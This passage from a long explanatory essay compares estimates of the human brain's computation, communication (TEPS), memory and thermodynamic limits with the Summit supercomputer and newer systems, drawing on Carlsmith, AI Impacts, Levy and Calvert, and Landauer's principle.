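On this count, the model's computing speed is at the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain and a hundredth of his central figure of 10^15. Summit's tensor cores could in theory have done the arithmetic for about 300,000 such streams of text at once, but memory would have been the obstacle in practice. A single stream needs less than a tenth of one Summit GPU's tensor-core speed, but all trillion parameters have to fit in memory, and news.at reports that every example in the model's documentation uses eight GPUs.

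Scaling up from this model to a whole brain is harder than scaling up from the retina, because nobody knows what share of the brain's abilities the model matches. It takes in text and images and produces text. It doesn't control a body, and its parameters don't change as it works, so it has no lasting memory of a conversation unless other software stores one. If it matches a tenth of what the brain does, the method gives 10^14 FLOP/s, and if it matches a hundredth, 10^15. It also isn't the most capable model. According to news.at, open Chinese models score higher on one index of ability, and the leading American companies don't publish the sizes of their best models.

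The choice of 100 tokens per second is also debatable. People speak at about 150 words a minute, or roughly three tokens per second, and at that speed the model needs only 3 × 10^11 FLOP/s. But speech is a small part of what the brain is doing while a person talks, and much human thinking produces no words. Models often generate long text to work through a problem before giving a short answer, so their output doesn't measure thinking speed either.

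A fairer comparison would set a task and a time limit, as Carlsmith does when he asks for code that solves a complex problem within an hour. In an hour at 100 tokens per second, the model produces 360,000 tokens and uses about 4 × 10^16 FLOP. If it solves the problem, then 10^13 FLOP/s was enough for that task. If ten copies have to work in parallel before one succeeds, the figure is 10^14 FLOP/s. Repeating the test across many tasks would show how much of the brain's work a computer of a given speed can do, without requiring a guess at what share of the brain each task uses. The test would give no figure for tasks that the model fails.

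## Comparing communication and memory instead of arithmetic

Summit ran HPCG at 2% of its Linpack speed because its processors were mostly waiting for data. A high FLOP/s rating therefore doesn't guarantee that a machine could run a program like the brain's at a reasonable speed. Moving data can also take far more energy than arithmetic. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, adding two 32-bit numbers may use about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory can use about 1.3 nanojoules, roughly 64,000 times as much.

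AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS*, first published in 2015, points out that communication gets harder as computers grow, because doubling the number of processors more than doubles the connections they need to exchange data quickly. The brain is a very large network, so AI Impacts suspects that communication limits it too. It proposes comparing brains with computers by how fast they pass signals around. Spikes carry most of the brain's long-distance signals, and they are easier to count than operations.

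### Traversed edges per second

In mathematics, a graph is a set of points (vertices) joined by links (edges). In a graph of the brain, the neurons are vertices and the synapses are edges. Traversed edges per second (TEPS) measures how fast a system can follow the edges.

The Graph 500 list ranks computers by traversed edges per second (TEPS). In its main test, the computer builds a large random graph and runs a breadth-first search from each of 64 randomly chosen vertices. Each search visits all the neighbours of the starting vertex, then all their unvisited neighbours, and so on until none remain. The score is the number of edges in the connected part of the graph divided by the search time. The test involves very little arithmetic, but the next vertex can be anywhere in memory, often on a different node.

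A brain can't run this test, so AI Impacts counts how many synapses receive a spike each second:

brain's TEPS = synapses × average spikes per second
= (1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14) × (0.1 to 2)
= 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14

The brain's TEPS is the same quantity as Carlsmith's spikes through synapses, which he puts at 10^13 to 10^15 per second. AI Impacts' estimate is relatively independent of Moravec's, which is based on the retina, but not of Kurzweil's or any other that multiplies synapses by firing rates, though AI Impacts describes it as relatively independent of earlier estimates based on computation. The advantage of TEPS is that it doesn't require converting spikes to FLOP.

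The comparison assumes that a spike is equivalent to one traversed edge. A spike's exact timing might carry extra information, but doubling the number of distinguishable times adds only one bit, and one of the AI Impacts researchers expects this to change the result by less than a factor of two. Vertices in the benchmark also have far fewer links than neurons do, with an average of 32, while AI Impacts estimates 3,600 to 6,400 per neuron. AI Impacts expects this difference to matter little because search time depends mainly on the total number of edges.

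### Converting TEPS into FLOP/s

AI Impacts also converted its estimate into FLOP/s. It found that eight supercomputers averaged 1.7 GTEPS (billion TEPS) per teraflops, with a median of 1.9. AI Impacts quotes the average but divides by the median, which gives 0.9 × 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain. Dividing by the average gives 1.1 × 10^16 to 3.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

The conversion assumes that the ratio of communication to arithmetic is the same in brains as in those eight computers. At 1.7 GTEPS per teraflops, a computer can do about 590 FLOP in the time it takes to traverse one edge. Applying this ratio to the brain assigns about 590 FLOP to every spike at every synapse, whereas Carlsmith allows 1 to 100. Nothing about neurons supports the higher number, and AI Impacts acknowledges that it hasn't investigated whether the ratio is similar in brains.

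The ratio doesn't hold for newer computers. Graph500 lists Frontier at 29,655 GTEPS. With a Linpack speed of 1.353 exaflops, that is 0.022 GTEPS per teraflops, nearly 80 times lower than the average AI Impacts found. Converting with Frontier's ratio would put the brain at 8 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s. An estimate of the brain shouldn't depend on how engineers design supercomputers, so the comparison is more reliable in TEPS.

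### Summit's Graph 500 result

Summit entered the Graph 500 list in November 2019, in fourth place. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, its graph had 2^40 vertices (1.1 trillion) and 2^44 edges (17.6 trillion), and took up 281.5 terabytes of memory. Each search took 2.294 seconds on average:

17.6 trillion edges ÷ 2.294 seconds = 7.67 trillion TEPS

The brain's range is 18 trillion to 640 trillion, so Summit was 2.3 to 83 times too slow to match it. In arithmetic, however, Summit was faster than the brain, based on the same count of spikes. Even at 100 FLOP per spike, the top of Carlsmith's range, matching the brain would take 1.8 × 10^15 to 6.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, and Summit's peak was 3 to 110 times that.

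However, the run used only 2,048 of Summit's 4,608 nodes, and none of its GPUs. Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Summit Ranks on Graph500 List* (2020) quotes Ramki Kannan, one of the researchers, as saying the team wanted to see how fast it could solve the problem with fewer resources. If speed had risen in proportion to the number of nodes, the whole machine would have reached 17.2 trillion TEPS without its GPUs, just short of the lowest figure for the brain. The machine would probably have done somewhat worse, because more nodes usually means more messages between them.

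The absence of the GPUs is a bigger limitation. They provided nearly all of Summit's arithmetic, but in 2018 it was hard to use a large group of GPUs for this kind of search. Pan, Pearce and Owens (2018), in *Scalable Breadth-First Search on a GPU Cluster*, attributed the difficulty to the high ratio of computing power to communication bandwidth. By handling vertices with many links separately from those with few, they reached 259.8 GTEPS, about 3% of Summit's speed using only its ordinary processors.

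A V100 can search a small graph quickly. The Graph500 list includes a single node with one V100 that reached 319 billion traversed edges per second (GTEPS) on a graph of 67 million vertices, with no need to wait for data from other nodes. Each Summit node averaged 3.7 GTEPS on a graph 16,000 times as large.

Better software has since made large GPU searches much faster. According to NVIDIA, a cluster of 8,192 H100s took first place in November 2025 with 410 trillion TEPS, using NVIDIA software that lets the GPUs send messages to one another without going through the CPUs. The cluster averaged 50 GTEPS per GPU. Summit's 27,648 GPUs would have needed only 0.65 GTEPS each to reach 18 trillion TEPS, so with similar software Summit might well have been within the brain's range.

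| System | Trillion TEPS | Share of the brain's low figure | Share of the brain's high figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit, 2,048 nodes without GPUs | 7.67 | 0.43 | 0.012 |
| Summit, scaled to all nodes without GPUs | 17.2 | 0.96 | 0.027 |
| Sequoia, 2014 | 23.8 | 1.3 | 0.037 |
| Frontier | 29.7 | 1.6 | 0.046 |
| Fugaku | 204 | 11 | 0.32 |
| H100 cluster, 2025 | 410 | 23 | 0.64 |

Sequoia, an older American supercomputer, had therefore reached the bottom of the brain's range four years before Summit's launch.

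All the machines' scores may be too high for this comparison, because the benchmark counts edges that the program never examines. Late in a search, most vertices have already been visited, so it is quicker to start from an unvisited vertex, check its neighbours until one is found that has been visited, and skip the remaining edges. Slides from the University of Notre Dame (2016) estimate that this can cut the number of edges examined by up to a factor of ten, and Summit's program used such a method. A brain simulation can't take the same shortcut, because every spike may affect the neuron that receives it. On the other hand, the benchmark's random graph is an especially hard case. If the brain's connections are mostly local, a program can keep connected neurons on the same node and send fewer messages.

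The Fudan University simulation gives a rough check on how fast GPUs can deliver real spikes. *Digital Twin Brain* reports that neurons in some of the smaller networks fired 7.6 times per second on average. The full simulation had 47.8 trillion synapses and ran 120 times slower than real time. If its neurons fired at the same average rate, it would have delivered about 3 trillion spikes through synapses per second, a sixth of the low estimate for the brain.

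### How much of the brain's energy goes on communication

AI Impacts took the energy the brain uses for communication as a sign that communication limits what the brain can do. From Lennie's figures, it estimated that at least 10% of the brain's energy goes to sending signals along axons. Levy and Calvert (2021) reported that communication uses 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex.

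Levy and Calvert first defined a neuron's computation as combining inputs until it has enough to fire, and wrote an equation for the bits of information it produces per joule. The equation requires separate energy figures for computation and communication, so they divided up the cortex's supply of ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy, instead of starting from the usual 20 watts, which is the energy in the glucose the brain takes in. The abstract of their preprint, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, gives 0.1 watts for computation in the cortex and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication, which is 35 times as much.

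One test of the equation was to predict how many inputs a neuron should need before it fires. Energy efficiency was highest at about 2,000 inputs, reasonably close to the 2,500 obtained by another method. This gives the paper's definition of computation some support.

The ratio still depends heavily on that definition, which counts spikes and transmitter release as communication and leaves little under computation except the receiving neuron's response. An earlier version of the analysis put computation at 0.2 watts and the ratio at just over 20. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) divides the energy by location instead, and finds that synapses use most of the cortex's energy, often close to 90% or more. Someone who thinks the brain computes at its synapses could conclude that computation uses more energy than communication.

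Levy and Calvert's factor of 35 is a ratio of energies and can't be turned into a ratio of speeds, so it doesn't mean that a computer needs 35 times as much communication as arithmetic to do the brain's work. But it does make it less likely that FLOP/s alone captures what makes that work demanding, because natural selection would have strongly favored less communication if the brain could do without it.

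### Memory

Oak Ridge advertised Summit as having more than 10 petabytes of memory. Most of this was flash storage inside the nodes, which is slower than working memory. Graph500 lists 1,048,576 gigabytes of memory for Summit's run on 2,048 nodes, or 512 gigabytes per node. At that rate, all 4,608 nodes would have had 2.4 petabytes of working memory for their ordinary processors.

The usual estimate of the brain's memory multiplies the number of synapses by the number of bits each one can store. At 4.7 bits per synapse, 10^14 synapses hold 59 terabytes and 10^15 hold 590 terabytes. Summit's working memory was 4 to 40 times these amounts. If synapses have only two distinguishable strengths, the total falls to between 12.5 and 125 terabytes.

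A computer would also have to store which neurons each synapse connects. Identifying one of 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits, so recording the receiving neuron for every synapse takes far more memory than recording the synapse's strength.

| What the computer stores | Bits per synapse | 10^14 synapses, petabytes | 10^15 synapses, petabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength, two levels | 1 | 0.013 | 0.13 |
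| Strength, 26 levels | 4.7 | 0.059 | 0.59 |
| Strength and receiving neuron | 42 | 0.52 | 5.2 |
| As much as Summit's graph used per edge | 128 | 1.6 | 16 |

Summit's working memory could therefore have held the strengths of all the brain's synapses, but it might not have had room for a record of which neurons they connect. A program could shrink that record if most connections are local, because identifying a nearby neuron takes fewer bits than identifying one anywhere in the brain.

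Steven Byrnes argues that a person learns far less information than their synapses could store in total. A synapse's strength may carry much less than 4.7 bits, for instance if many synapses store parts of the same memory so that it survives the loss of a few. A program that only had to store what a person knows could leave out this duplication.

The speed of thought gives a rough check on the estimate of 59 terabytes from counting synapses. According to ZME Science, a review by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister found that people think and act at about 10 bits per second, however fast information arrives from their senses. Someone who stored every one of those bits for a billion seconds, or 31 years, would accumulate 10^10 bits, or 1.25 gigabytes, about 47,000 times less than the synapse estimate.

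The check is weak, because people also learn without deliberate thought. A child learns to recognise faces and catch a ball from sights and sensations that carry far more than 10 bits per second, and nobody knows how much of that information the brain keeps. An estimate based on language models falls in between. At one byte per parameter, Mistral Large 4 needs 1.05 terabytes, which would fit in the working memory of three Summit nodes. The model stores more facts than any person remembers but lacks many physical skills, so its size doesn't establish how much memory a machine would need for everything a person learns.

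## Why the brain estimates differ, and where Summit falls among them

Most of the brain estimates covered so far lie between 10^13 and 10^21 FLOP/s. Summit's peak was 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, so it was between 20,000 times faster than a brain and 5,000 times slower. Some of this spread comes from disagreement about facts, such as how often neurons fire, and the rest comes from estimators answering different questions.

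### Four meanings of "equivalent"

Carlsmith sorts the possible meanings of "the FLOP/s equivalent to the human brain" into four groups. The loosest is the FLOP/s a computer needs to do the brain's tasks by any method. His own question is close to this one, but he asks only how many FLOP/s would be enough, which is easier to answer than how many are necessary. He uses a bridge analogy to show why. If someone counts 100,000 bricks in a town's old bridge, the town knows that 100,000 are enough to build one, but it has learned very little about the minimum, because a better design might use half as many.

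A count of the brain's signals has the same limitation. Paul Christiano expected the gap between sufficient computation and the minimum needed to be small for at least some tasks, namely those the brain does nearly optimally using most of its resources. Carlsmith didn't investigate this.

A stricter meaning requires the computer to do the tasks the way a brain does. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up, whereas a true emulation of the writer's brain would either recall the memory or report that it had none.

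Under this meaning, it is hard to decide how brain-like a program must be. A program could divide its work between two halves, as the brain does between its hemispheres, and do everything else as efficiently as possible. It isn't obvious whether that counts. The problem exists even for machines that engineers understand completely. Carlsmith asks what it would take to play the video game *Donkey Kong* "the way" an MOS 6502, an early microprocessor, plays it. A program could copy the chip's individual transistors, its logic gates or only its overall design, and each would take a different amount of computation.

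Counting operations at too low a level can greatly inflate the estimate. One of Summit's V100 chips has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times per second. Counting one FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the 10^14 FLOP/s that Carlsmith lists as the chip's speed.

A third meaning covers only systems that people could find by training or engineering. Carlsmith prefers the version that measures the FLOP/s used by the first human-built systems to do these tasks, because it bears most directly on when such systems might arrive. But estimating it requires knowing which kinds of training produce which abilities.

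The remaining meanings are other analogies with computers. A promising one is to imagine a perfect programmer and ask how many FLOP/s would be enough for any useful task the programmer could get the machine to do. For a V100, this gives the chip's actual speed. For a brain, we would first have to define programming, which might include only talking and teaching, or might include adjusting the neurons directly.

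The published estimates are not all of the same quantity. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap concerns the computation needed to copy a brain, and its inputs imply about 10^21 FLOP/s for a model with ion channels. Drexler estimated the computation needed to do a brain's tasks, and got about 10^13 FLOP/s from image classification. These figures could both be right because they are for different things. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s falls between them in approach as well as size, since he uses a fairly brain-like model as evidence of how much computation would be enough for the tasks.

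### Where the orders of magnitude come from

Factual disagreements are easiest to compare on a logarithmic scale, where multiplying factors means adding their orders of magnitude. The table shows how much each choice can change an estimate.

| Choice | Low | High | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of synapses | 10^14 | 10^15 | 1 |
| Spikes per synapse per second, Carlsmith's range | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
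| Spikes per synapse per second, with older estimates | 0.1 | 200 | 3.3 |
| Operations per spike | 1 | 100 | 2 |
| Updates per synapse per second, on spikes or at every time step | 0.1 to 1 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 3 to 5 |
| Detail, from a spiking network to small molecules | 10^18 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP/s | 7 |
| Detail, the roadmap's whole table | 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^43 FLOP/s | 28 |

Carlsmith's range for synapses runs from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Of these four orders of magnitude, one comes from the number of synapses, one from the firing rate and two from the operations per spike. If a program updates every synapse at every time step, the number of steps per second replaces the firing rate, and the highest figure becomes 10^15 synapses × 10^4 steps per second × 100 operations, or 10^21 FLOP/s.

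Precision changes how fast the machine runs, not how many operations a model of the brain needs. Summit's tensor-core peak is 1.2 orders of magnitude higher than its 64-bit peak. Freitas applied precision to the brain estimate instead, dividing his count of bits by 64, which lowered the estimate by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

Multiplying the lowest values together, and then the highest, gives a wider range than the evidence may justify, because it is unlikely that every factor is at the same extreme. Suppose each of Carlsmith's three ranges has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale. The widths then combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

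√(1² + 1² + 2²) ≈ 2.4 orders of magnitude

The 90% range for the total would be about 6 × 10^13 to 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, instead of 10^13 to 10^17.

The errors probably aren't independent, though. Carlsmith points out that if synapses do complicated computation that no model can simplify, then dendrites probably do too. He also has the impression that experts tend to favor either simplicity or complexity on every factor, so an expert who is wrong about one may be wrong about the others in the same direction. Correlated errors are a reason to keep the wider range. Carlsmith describes his own low and high values as neither principled nor fully independent.

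Some disputes about biology hardly affect the estimates. Neuroscientists disagree about whether glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, process information. The brain has about as many glia as neurons, so even if each one needed as much computation as a neuron, the total would at most double, an increase of 0.3 orders of magnitude. The choice between spikes and time steps changes the estimate by at least three orders of magnitude.

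Electrical synapses, which connect some neurons directly, could add a lot to the estimate. Chris Eliasmith, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, suggested modelling them as connections that update at every time step. With millisecond steps, each would need 1,000 updates per second, compared with about one for an ordinary synapse, so they would have to be about 1,000 times rarer than ordinary synapses to avoid dominating the total. They do seem to be much rarer, but Carlsmith leaves them out mainly because neuroscientists treat their role as minor.

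### Summit against each estimate

The next table divides Summit's two peak speeds by a range of brain estimates.

| Brain estimate, FLOP/s | Example | Summit's 64-bit peak ÷ brain | Summit's tensor-core peak ÷ brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Bottom of Carlsmith's range | 20,000 | 330,000 |
| 10^14 | Moravec, from the retina | 2,000 | 33,000 |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith's central figure | 200 | 3,300 |
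| 10^16 | Kurzweil, 2005 | 20 | 330 |
| 10^17 | Top of Carlsmith's range | 2 | 33 |
| 10^18 | Roadmap's printed figure for a spiking network | 1/5 | 3.3 |
| 10^19 | Zanichelli and colleagues | 1/50 | 1/3 |
| 10^21 | Carlsmith's upper figure | 1/5,000 | 1/300 |

Lower precision multiplies every ratio by about 16, but it changes whether Summit or the brain is faster only in the 10^18 row. Using Summit's slowest result, 2.9 × 10^15 FLOP/s on HPCG, makes Summit slower than the brain in the 10^16 and 10^17 rows. Summit was faster on every one of its FLOP/s measures if the brain needs 10^15 FLOP/s or less, and slower on all of them if the brain needs 10^19 or more, so the choice of measure affects the answer only between those figures.

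Precision matters more for a single chip. Carlsmith observes that computers already on sale in 2020 covered the estimates he found most plausible. His example is the V100, which runs at about 10^14 FLOP/s and cost about $10,000. The chip reaches that speed only on its tensor cores. In 64-bit arithmetic it runs at about 7 × 10^12 FLOP/s, just below the bottom of his range.

### How likely each figure is

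Carlsmith's overall view is that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do the brain's tasks, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10^21. These estimates cover any program that does those tasks. He gives more detailed odds for one kind of brain-like model, which has a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each with roughly the same role as in the brain, and which does the tasks as well as the brain does.

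| FLOP/s the model needs | Probability |
|---|---|
| Less than 10^13 | 15% |
| 10^13 to 10^15 | 30% |
| 10^15 to 10^17 | 30% |
| 10^17 to 10^21 | 20% |
| More than 10^21 | 5% |

These odds give a 75% chance that the model needs less than 10^17 FLOP/s. If the next 20% is spread evenly over its four orders of magnitude, the chance that Summit was fast enough is about 77% at its 64-bit peak and 83% at its tensor-core peak. The chance that either speed was enough for the tasks alone should be at least as high, because a program that doesn't have to resemble a brain may need less. These estimates cover only arithmetic, not memory or communication.

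The odds are one person's judgement, and Carlsmith says they were still shifting late in his project. His reasons are stronger for some rows than for others. For the brain to need less than 10^13, neurons would have to fire even less often than he assumes, or one FLOP would have to cover several spikes. He considers both possible but suspects that many experts would find such a figure too low. He sees little positive evidence for anything above 10^17, but gives that range 20%, mostly because researchers have needed large networks to imitate single neurons, synapses may need updating at every time step, and there may be a mistake nobody has noticed.

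The experts he spoke to often disagreed because they started from different defaults. Some, such as Markus Meister, start from simple models that have had some success and want a strong reason to add anything, while others start from the full complexity of the biology and want a strong reason to simplify. Stephen Larson, who works on simulating the worm *C. elegans*, thinks that while nobody knows how much simplification is possible, people should plan for the highest estimates. There is usually too little evidence to justify departing from either default, so the default largely determines the answer.

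Larson's approach makes sense for deciding what to include in a simulation, since leaving out something essential would ruin it, but it is less suitable for making a best guess. Carlsmith rightly argues that being unable to rule out a high figure is no reason to expect one, although the same applies to very low figures.

More data might not settle the matter. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, two more of the experts, applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, the chip in the *Donkey Kong* example. Although they could observe and alter every part of it, the methods found interesting patterns but didn't reveal how the chip processes information. If those methods fail on a chip with a few thousand transistors, complete recordings of a brain might not show which details a model can leave out.

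The experts weren't a representative sample either. Carlsmith admits to a bias towards lower figures, which could have come partly from who was willing to talk to him and whom other experts recommended. A neuroscientist who considers the question meaningless, for example, is less likely to agree to an interview. No survey of the field shows how large this effect is.

### Figures adopted in 2026

Recent papers often use a brain figure from earlier work to calculate something else. In *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, Sharma (2026) estimates how much machine computation a civilisation could run on the energy it commands, and expresses the result in brains. He uses 10^16 FLOP/s per brain, from a range of 10^15 to 10^17. He calculates that if all the energy humanity now uses went to computing, it could power 2 × 10^25 FLOP/s, or two billion brains. At Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15, the same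 computation would equal 20 billion brains.

That paper adds no evidence for 10^16. Sharma presents the figure as a rough benchmark and supports it by citing the roadmap and Levy and Calvert's work on the brain's energy use. He says the figure adjusts for the roughly 95% of neural energy used for communication rather than computation, but a share of energy can't be converted into a number of operations. Treating his paper as further support for 10^16 would mean counting the older sources twice.

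Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, faces a similar choice. He estimates how many AI systems with traits such as stable goals and a consistent personality might exist in the coming decades. In one of his two methods, he projects the total capacity of AI chips and divides a share of it by the computation he assumes each mind uses. At 10^15 FLOP/s per mind, a given set of chips supports ten times as many minds as at 10^16. His broader conclusion depends less on this assumption, because he expects demand to limit the number of digital minds more than computing power does.

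The brain estimate a paper adopts can also determine a conclusion that looks like a separate finding. Sharma reports that the brain is between about 30 and 3,000 times as energy-efficient as current AI hardware, which he puts at 10^12 FLOP per joule. He calculates the brain's efficiency by dividing an assumed 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s by 20 watts. With 10^13 FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range, the same division gives 5 × 10^11 FLOP per joule, which would make the hardware twice as efficient as the brain.

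## The energy cost of erasing information

Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can't erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Carlsmith uses this limit to argue that a computer is unlikely to need more than about 10^21 FLOP/s to do the brain's tasks, an approach he calls the limit method.

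### Why erasure releases heat

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, proposed in 1961 that erasing information requires a minimum amount of energy. A one-bit memory is enough to make the argument. In this memory, a particle sits in one of two wells separated by a barrier, where the left well stands for 0 and the right well for 1. To erase the bit, a procedure must leave the particle in the left well whichever well it started in, which reduces the number of possible states from two to one.

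Entropy depends on the number of possible states. For W equally likely states it is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. The erasure therefore changes the memory's entropy by

k ln 1 − k ln 2 = −k ln 2

The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow the total entropy of the memory and its surroundings to fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least k ln 2. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb an amount of heat Q. This gives

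Q ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, about the temperature of a warm room, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693, or 2.87 × 10^-21 joules. Erasing a terabyte could take as little as 23 billionths of a joule.

Erasing the bit dissipates energy because information is lost, not because the particle moves. Someone who knew that the particle was on the right could move it to the left slowly and recover nearly all the energy they put in. This is impossible when the particle's position is unknown, because the same procedure has to work whichever side it starts on.

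### Tests with beads, magnets and atoms

For fifty years nobody could measure so little heat. In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues built a one-bit memory from a glass bead two micrometres across, which sat in water in one of two wells made by a laser. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) explains how to calculate the heat from the bead's path. Multiplying the force of the trap by each small distance the bead moves gives the energy that passes into the water, and adding these amounts over a full cycle gives the heat of one erasure. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, report that the average heat fell as they made the erasure slower, settling at kT ln 2.

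In 2014 Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer repeated the test more precisely, using a trap that created the two wells with electronic feedback. They also ran a control in which they manipulated the particle in a similar way without reducing its number of possible states. They could do this with almost no net work, so the work required in the main test was due to the erasure.

*Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014) describes a test on tiny magnetic islands, which are closer to a practical computer memory than a bead in water is. The heat released agreed with the limit to within two standard deviations. *Heat production and error probability relation in Landauer reset at effective temperature* (2016) extends the tests to a micromechanical memory and includes erasures that sometimes fail. The chance of failure leaves some uncertainty about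 the bit's final state, which lowers the minimum heat. If one erasure in ten fails, the minimum is 53% of kT ln 2.

*Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) reviews two further experiments. One found that the principle holds for a single atom. The other moved electric charge slowly through a resistor without erasing any known information, and released much less energy than kT ln 2. *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* (2026) examines how much extra energy a fast erasure needs in a memory with little friction. It covers erasures ranging from those slow enough for the memory to stay at the temperature of its surroundings to those too quick for it to exchange heat with them.

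### John Norton's objection

John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, has disputed the principle since 2005. He objects that the usual proofs treat a memory with an unknown bit like a gas that can fill both halves of its container, although the particle in a memory is in one well and can't reach the other. Norton therefore denies that the two wells form a single set of possible states with entropy k ln 2, and without that entropy the proofs fail.

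James Ladyman and colleagues replied with a proof intended to avoid this step. They argue that a device that could erase unknown bits using less than kT ln 2 of energy per bit on average could be combined with a one-particle engine to turn heat into work, which would violate the second law. Norton answered that their proof allows idealised steps that would already break the second law.

Norton's later objection concerns thermal noise, which can by chance reverse any step in a computation at the molecular scale. He calculates that making a step finish with odds of about twenty to one creates roughly 3k of entropy, more than four times k ln 2, whether or not the step erases anything. The result of the charge-transfer experiment leaves out the energy used by the equipment that drove the charge, which weakens its apparent conflict with his argument.

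Neither objection does much to weaken an upper limit on how many steps the brain can take. If Norton is right about noise, each step uses more energy than Landauer's minimum, so the brain can take fewer steps. His objection to the proofs would matter if somebody found a way to erase unknown bits with less energy than that minimum, but none of these experiments measured an average energy below it when a bit was reliably erased.

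### From 20 watts to 10^21 FLOP/s

At body temperature, 310 kelvin, kT ln 2 is 2.97 × 10^-21 joules. The brain's ceiling is then

20 watts ÷ (2.97 × 10^-21 joules) = 6.7 × 10^21 erasures per second

Carlsmith rounds this to 7 × 10^21. *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (Sandberg 2016) gives 1.6 × 10^22, more than twice as much, because it uses a limit of only 1.3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. The formula needs the natural logarithm of 2 (0.693), but Sandberg probably used the base-10 logarithm (0.301), which gives 1.29 × 10^-21 joules.

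An 8-bit FLOP, such as an addition or multiplication, starts with two 8-bit numbers and ends with one. Many pairs of numbers give the same result, so the result alone isn't enough to recover the inputs, and a computer that overwrites them erases at least 8 bits.

Real circuits lose many more bits than an ideal design would, because they build each operation out of simple gates that discard information. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. If the inputs are random, the gate loses about 1.2 of the 2 input bits. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) estimates that an operation on N-bit numbers loses N bits in an ideal design and N log N in a more realistic one.

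| Bits erased per FLOP | Basis | Most FLOP/s on 20 watts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One erasure per operation | 7 × 10^21 |
| 8 | 8-bit numbers, ideal circuit | 8 × 10^20 |
| 24 | 8-bit numbers, Takahashi's N log N | 3 × 10^20 |
| 64 | 64-bit numbers, ideal circuit | 10^20 |
| About 700 | Current multiplier circuits | 10^19 |

The second row gives Carlsmith's bound of about 10^21. The 10^19 in the last row is his figure for current multipliers, and the 700 erasures are calculated from it.

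So far, these figures only limit a conventional computer that runs on the brain's power. Applying them to the brain's tasks takes a further assumption about this ratio:

FLOP/s needed to match the brain ÷ bits the brain erases per second

If the ratio is no more than one eighth, 10^21 FLOP/s is enough. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted thought the ratio was multiple orders of magnitude below 1. But Landauer's principle doesn't guarantee this, so he doesn't call the method airtight.

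The philosopher of physics David Wallace gave the example of finding the two prime factors of a large number. This can take an enormous amount of arithmetic, but in theory it requires no erasures, because the number and its factors determine each other and no information is lost in going from one to the other. Michael Frank, who works on computers that avoid erasure, thought the brain might also use nearly reversible processes in its computation. Too little is known about the brain to rule this out.

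Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap gives 10^25 FLOP/s for a model that tracks the concentrations of small molecules in the brain. With 8-bit numbers, a computer at the Landauer limit would need about 240 kilowatts to run this model, while the brain itself uses 20 watts. The computer needs more power because it has to calculate how the molecules diffuse, which happens in the brain without any calculation. If the brain's tasks depended on that much chemical detail, 10^21 FLOP/s would be too low.

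Carlsmith still thinks the brain's tasks are unlikely to need more than the bound. Some of the experts were quite confident of this, partly for reasons that don't rely directly on Landauer's principle, and his other methods mostly give lower figures. His case for the bound therefore depends partly on those methods.

### How far below the ceiling the brain works

The limit method gives a maximum, and the true figure could be lower by any amount. In late 2018 Summit drew 9.8 megawatts during its Linpack run, enough for 3.4 × 10^27 erasures per second at 300 kelvin. At 64 erasures per operation, the maximum is 5 × 10^25 FLOP/s, which is 370 million times the 1.44 × 10^17 FLOP/s that Summit achieved.

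Neurons also appear to use far more energy than the thermodynamic minimum. In 1998, Simon Laughlin and colleagues used measurements from blowfly eyes to estimate that neurons use 10^5 to 10^8 times the minimum for each bit they transmit. At those rates, a human brain that used all of its 20 watts to transmit bits could handle between 7 × 10^13 and 7 × 10^16 bits per second. This is a rough estimate of what the brain does, not an upper limit, because it is based on the energy neurons actually use. It falls within Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, although transmitting a bit isn't the same as performing a FLOP.

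Two older calculations that Sandberg reports give similar results. The physicist Karlheinz Meier estimated that one synaptic transmission uses 10^-14 joules, which is 3 million times kT ln 2, and that one spike uses 10^-10 joules. Ralph Merkle estimated that a spike uses 5 × 10^-15 joules for each jump between the gaps in an axon's insulation, where it is renewed. At that rate, 10 watts would power 2 × 10^15 jumps per second.

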